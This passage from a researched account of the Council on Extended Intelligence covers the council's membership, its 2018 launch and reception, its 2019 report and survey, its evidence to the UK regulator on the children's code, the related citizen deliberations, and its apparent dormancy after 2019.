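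Sorting people by workplace hides some of their experience. Ali Shah, for example, asked how a single measure of wellbeing could work both for him in Britain and for his extended family in Kashmir. But the shortage still affected the Council's discussions. In the 2019 report, a single member, Tsegaye, gave "an African perspective" on GDP and later described how "most cultures in Africa" treat the individual.

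The companies building the most advanced AI were nearly absent too. Google is the only one with someone on the list: Cerf, who helped design the internet and is listed as an "Internet Pioneer". The list has nobody from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook or Baidu. The council objected to business models built on tracking people, and it could speak more freely without the firms that used them. But it also wanted developers to change how they design systems, and few people who could have ordered that change had agreed to its statement.

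These gaps matter more for the Council than for an ordinary expert panel because participation was its central ideal. The founders wanted measures of success to reflect the values of the communities that use them, "including developing countries and vulnerable groups worldwide". Jim Dratwa of the European Commission, a Council member, warned against letting any small group, however expert, define the common good for others. He suggested asking, whenever someone says "we", who is included and where the others are.

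A council of experts can still promote participation if it consults other people, as the twelve-city project was meant to do. But the founders had chosen the three priority areas before anyone else joined. Critics had objected to the same practice in earlier public engagement by Farooque's centre.

The leadership knew about part of the problem. In the conversation with Tang, transcribed on SayIt, Uhl said the members had diverse interests but were "not as diverse yet as we want" culturally. Some members from East Asia wanted to set up a regional branch, and the Council planned two committees, one on strategy and one on membership. Uhl said the Council still had to agree on guidelines for admitting new people, so it seems to have grown without them in its first year.

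### How people joined, and what they agreed to

Tang, for example, told Uhl, "Basically, I joined through John", meaning Havens. Havens was at a Vatican meeting, organised by Sachs, where Tang gave a talk on AI and participatory democracy. He took an interest in Tang's practice of "radical transparency", which includes publishing transcripts of conversations, and in the idea that it could help create digital twins of people that others could interact with. Tang also emphasised that people should first agree on norms for AI together, then try them out in regulatory experiments, and only then write them into code. Havens introduced Tang to Karachalios.

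Tang already knew several members. Pentland had visited Taiwan for a technology congress, and Sarah Spiekermann had been at the Vatican meeting. Sachs is also on the Council's list. Ito and Havens had met at an invited roundtable. Kevin Slavin, who wrote the original essay on extended intelligence with Ito, also became a member. If Tang's experience was typical, recruiting at conferences would explain why the members were concentrated around a few institutions, since people who recruit there tend to find others who already get invited.

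Joining required little more than agreeing with the vision statement. Members could then choose a project. Tang picked the one on indicators because it was closest to Tang's daily work as a digital minister, and took part by joining calls and following shared documents. The distinction between members and newcomers was loose. Uhl greeted Tang in June 2019 as someone who was just joining, although the Council had quoted Tang among its members four months earlier.

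The other members appear to have contributed to varying degrees. The Council quoted 38 members in the 2019 report, fewer than half of those on the later list. Buolamwini, Sachs, Zittrain and Lessig are not among the 38, although Lessig recorded a video for the website. Some of the people not quoted in the report may have joined after it was published.

Members also spoke only for themselves, and the Council added a disclaimer that their quotations were personal views, not the official positions of their organisations. Cerf did not commit Google to anything by joining, nor did Kaili commit the European Parliament. The Council blurred this distinction when it described its launch members as including "representatives from the EU Parliament, the UK House of Lords", since neither body had joined or endorsed the statement.

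## How was the launch announced and received, and what followed?

The founders announced the Council with a press release and an article by Joi Ito on 22 June 2018, and IEEE SA advertised a webinar about it for July. Several of those who then publicised it did so favourably, but they had ties to the Council or relied mainly on its own texts. The Council published a report in February 2019, and there is hardly any public trace of its work after that June.

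### The announcement

IEEE and the MIT Media Lab issued the press release from Piscataway, New Jersey, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both press contacts had New Jersey telephone numbers, so IEEE probably handled the publicity.

After complaining about technologists' faith in progress, Don Wright appealed to everyone who develops technology to "collectively assume responsibility for what we build". John C. Havens said the Council would work against thinking that values "functionality and speed to market" over society, culture and the environment. He asked only that society, culture and the environment count as much as functionality and speed, a milder goal than the Council's mission of putting people and the planet above profit.

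Ito said that anyone who wants to integrate powerful algorithms into society must think about how systems adapt, and must proceed "with respect for and input from" the people affected. He spent the rest of his statement praising IEEE's leadership and its open process. Neither he, Wright nor Havens used the term "extended intelligence", and the release didn't define it, so readers had to visit the Council's website to find out what its name meant. The release described the three projects and what each would produce, but set no deadlines.

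In his article, Ito wrote that the Council's mandate was to ensure that "these tools benefit people and the planet", make systems more robust and resilient, and do not reinforce harmful biases. This description fits the project on extended intelligence well, but it does not mention personal data or economic indicators, the subjects of the other two projects.

The IEEE Standards Association scheduled a webinar for 17 July 2018, at which the heads of both founding bodies, Ito and Konstantinos Karachalios, were to speak alongside Uhl, Kaspersen and Barabas. Wright had appealed to people who build technology, but the organisers aimed the webinar at the general public. They thought people needed "reassurance" that humans make mistakes but are "not inherently broken in need of fixing". This reassurance fit oddly with the Council's warning that surveillance could lead to authoritarianism.

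The World Governments Summit, an annual gathering in Dubai, also published an undated notice about the Council that mostly repeats the vision statement.

### Coverage and criticism

InformationWeek described the Council's plans in detail in July 2018 and compared it with a smaller, informal group in Washington State. That group, about 40 people from the services firm Avanade, start-ups, universities and elsewhere, hoped to write a short statement of values for designers of intelligent systems. Their model was the Agile Manifesto, which a group of software developers wrote in 2001. Florin Rotar of Avanade thought the field needed both principles that work almost like a constitution and practical guidance for everyday use. The Council's vision statement already contained principles, and the two templates the Council had promised would have provided the guidance.

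Uhl told the magazine that the Council would ask "How can we cooperate?" rather than who controls whom. This is hard to reconcile with the project on digital identity, which was about who controls people's data. In the same article, Karachalios complained that most people cannot access, control or share their data on anything like equal terms with the third parties that use it.

The article is a good record of what the Council planned but weak evidence of what outsiders thought of it, because its author had just joined IEEE's ethics group and quoted only the Council's leaders about it. The author cautioned that the results of such groups "may not be obvious or even available yet", which was fair a few weeks after the launch.

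*Don't fear AI, Extended Intelligence is coming to the rescue*, a piece by Gallarate in Screenshot magazine, was warmer. The magazine gives only the date of an update, May 2020, but the text probably dates from before September 2019, because Gallarate calls Ito the director of the Media Lab and says the Council is "just starting" to promote its agenda. Gallarate discloses no tie to the Council and credits it with "paving the way" to a future in which people see machines as extensions of themselves, citing the Council's website and Ito's manifesto as evidence. Gallarate quotes no critic and does not ask what the Council had achieved.

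Other organisations simply shared what the Council had published. The Living Library reprinted the vision statement. The 5Rights Foundation publicised the 2019 report and invited its readers to respond, but the Foundation's chair, Beeban Kidron, had helped to write the report.

There is no known independent criticism of the Council by name, and no known scholarly assessment of its work. The lack of criticism does not mean that people agreed with the Council. It had no power over anyone, so a company that disliked its views on tracking had little reason to respond.

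### What the Council delivered

The table below compares the Council's main plans with the public record. "Not traceable" means no public evidence of the result has been found, though the Council may have done the work privately.

| Plan | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to extended intelligence | No date | Partly delivered in the 2019 report; the curriculum is not traceable |
| Data policy template | No date | Not traceable |
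| Wellbeing indicator template | No date | Not traceable |
| Evidence on the UK children's code | 2018 | Delivered |
| Citizen deliberations with Arizona State University | 2019 | Took place by 2020; the Council's part is not traceable |
| Publication of survey responses | Summer 2019 | Not traceable |
| Two committees | Summer 2019 | Not traceable |
| Follow-up report | End of 2019 | Apparently not delivered |

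### The 2019 report and its survey

The Council on Extended Intelligence published *The Case for Extended Intelligence* as a "Request for Input". Each section ended with questions for academics, engineers, policymakers and the general public, who could answer by name or anonymously in an online survey. The Council promised to use the answers as "a primary tool for guiding our rewrites".

Some of the questions were good. The Council asked policymakers whether people's need to protect their data conflicts with society's need to use it for the common good, a question its own members had not settled. It asked the public what data they would most willingly share and what protections they wanted in return. But it also asked whether it made them "less fearful or confused" to think of AI as a "capability" instead of a "killer robot" or a living thing. In asking this, the Council assumed that people's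 fears come from a misunderstanding. Someone who expected to lose a job to a machine they understood well would have found the question hard to answer.

The survey was the main way for people outside the Council to influence its ideas, so the missing responses matter more than a late publication normally would. Without them, nobody can tell how many people answered or whether the Council changed its mind about anything.

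The report also did not include the two templates. The team on digital identity set out principles and quoted from the Council's evidence on children's data. The team on indicators proposed workshops where policymakers from across the United Nations system would compare existing measures of wellbeing, and others where city officials would work with local civil society groups. It named New York, Santa Monica and Winnipeg as possible places. The Council counted this work among three programmes "taking place in 2019", but the team described only what "one could imagine" doing and named no partner that had agreed to take part.

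### Evidence on the children's code

The plan the Council most clearly carried out was to submit evidence to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to write an Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets standards for how online services may process the data of children who use them. The ICO asked for views before drafting it. The ICO's *Responses to the call for evidence on the Age Appropriate Design Code* includes an entry for the Council, along with entries for Google, Facebook and several children's charities. According to the law firm Wiggin (2018), the ICO published 85 responses.

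The Council on Extended Intelligence reproduced parts of its evidence in the 2019 report. It recommended privacy terms that a child or parent would write and software could read. It also recommended that the ICO prioritize "societal, rather than technical or economic, metrics of success" when deciding what the code meant and covered. The Council argued that data acts as a legal proxy for a child online, and can describe the child in such detail that collecting it has serious legal and ethical consequences.

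The most practical of these ideas was giving children their own privacy terms. Online services normally write the terms and users accept them, and the Council wanted to reverse that. It did not explain, in the parts it reproduced, what would happen if a service refused the child's terms. The advice on metrics would have been harder for a regulator to apply, because the Council did not specify in those parts which metrics it meant.

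The 5Rights Foundation's *ICO's Children's Code Strategy 2024-25* (2024) describes the code as the first of its kind in the world, with 15 standards that have been enforceable since 2021, and credits it with design changes at major technology companies. The foundation campaigns on these issues, so it is not a neutral judge of the code's effects. There is no evidence that the Council influenced the code. Kidron's foundation also sent the ICO its own response, so her views could have reached the regulator without the Council.

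### The citizen deliberations

Mahmud Farooque and Katina Michael of Arizona State University were to lead discussions in twelve cities. For these discussions, the Council linked to the website of "We, the Internet", a project that the French organisation Missions Publiques had started.

The Council's report seems to get the timing of the twelve pilots wrong. It described them as upcoming, but the organiser's leaflet, *Global Citizens' Dialogue "We, the Internet"*, dates them to December 2018, two months before the report. Farooque, whom the Council quoted, spoke of pilots "this year" and larger deliberations in 2019, so he was probably speaking in 2018. The leaflet lists pilot sites in Ghana, Uganda, Rwanda, India and a Rohingya refugee camp, among others, a much wider range of places than the Council's members came from.

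The pilots may also have let ordinary people help choose the questions, as Farooque had hoped. According to Missions Publiques' *We, the Internet*, participants raised the environment in 2018, and the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy, added it to its 2020 agenda. This is the organiser's own account, and others may have been pressing for the same change. Five workshops on disinformation and digital identity followed in 2019.

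The full deliberation took place in October 2020, a year later than Farooque had expected. Missions Publiques had planned for more than 20,000 people in over 120 countries to meet face to face. About 5,500 people from over 70 countries took part, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects. Missions Publiques says they came from more than 80 countries.

Arizona State led the American part of *We the Internet*. Its Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes planned for about 100 people to meet online on 24 and 25 October, in groups of six to eight with a facilitator. The sessions covered data, AI and the digital public sphere. *U.S. Dialogues on the Future of the Internet* (2020), a call for volunteers by ECAST, a network that organises public discussions of science, offered a $75 gift card to those who attended both days. The organisers selected participants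 for a mix of backgrounds, and the payment may have helped them recruit people who would not have given up a weekend unpaid.

None of these organisers mentions the Council when describing the project. Missions Publiques lists UNESCO, the European Commission, Arizona State, Google and Facebook among its partners. Google and Facebook depend on the kind of tracking the Council opposed. The Council may have contributed little beyond the two members who already worked at Arizona State.

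### The Cambridge meeting and the missing report

Uhl told Audrey Tang in June 2019 that the Council had just held a members' meeting in Cambridge. His remarks, in a transcript on SayIt, are the only known account of the meeting. He said the challenge was now to put the report into practice, and that the Council had decided to begin by showcasing its members' existing projects.

Some members also hoped to hold a workshop in Asia later that year and perhaps translate the report into Mandarin. Uhl thought they might have to reframe extended intelligence to suit each place. Tang agreed that cultural translation mattered more than translating the text, and suggested a "cheap and cheerful" workshop to produce a glossary. Taiwan was planning something similar with Canada, to describe Taiwan's practices of public deliberation in new English terms. Tang also offered to find translators. There is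 no public sign that the showcase, the workshop or the translation went ahead.

The follow-up report, due at the end of 2019, was meant to present the results of the Council's three programmes and the public's responses. The Council's website lists only the February report, which suggests that the Council never published a second one.

### Ito's resignation and the Council today

In September 2019, Ito resigned as director of the Media Lab over the laboratory's ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who had donated to it. The Council's follow-up report was due about three months later. No known source says that the resignation ended or delayed the Council's work. The Council had promised to publish the survey responses by that summer, so it may already have been running late.

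The Council now looks dormant, although neither founding body seems to have announced its closure. In November 2025, its website still had notices that survey responses would be featured in work "to come later in 2019" and that videos of Sarah Spiekermann and Danielle Wood were "coming soon". In 2026, the MIT Media Lab's project page still described the laboratory and IEEE SA as "joining forces to launch" the Council. Of the 13 people the MIT Media Lab lists under the project, ten, including Ito, have titles that begin with "Former".

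Ito became president of the Chiba Institute of Technology in Japan in 2023. The Council's website still lists Karachalios as managing director of IEEE SA, but its member list is too old to show where he works now.

Havens moved into sustainability work at IEEE. An undated profile from Georgetown University's Berkley Center, *John C. Havens*, describes him as staff director of Planet Positive 2030, an IEEE programme that produced guidance on "ecosystem and human flourishing" and inspired a new series of standards. The Council had described its goal in almost the same words, but the profile does not mention the Council.
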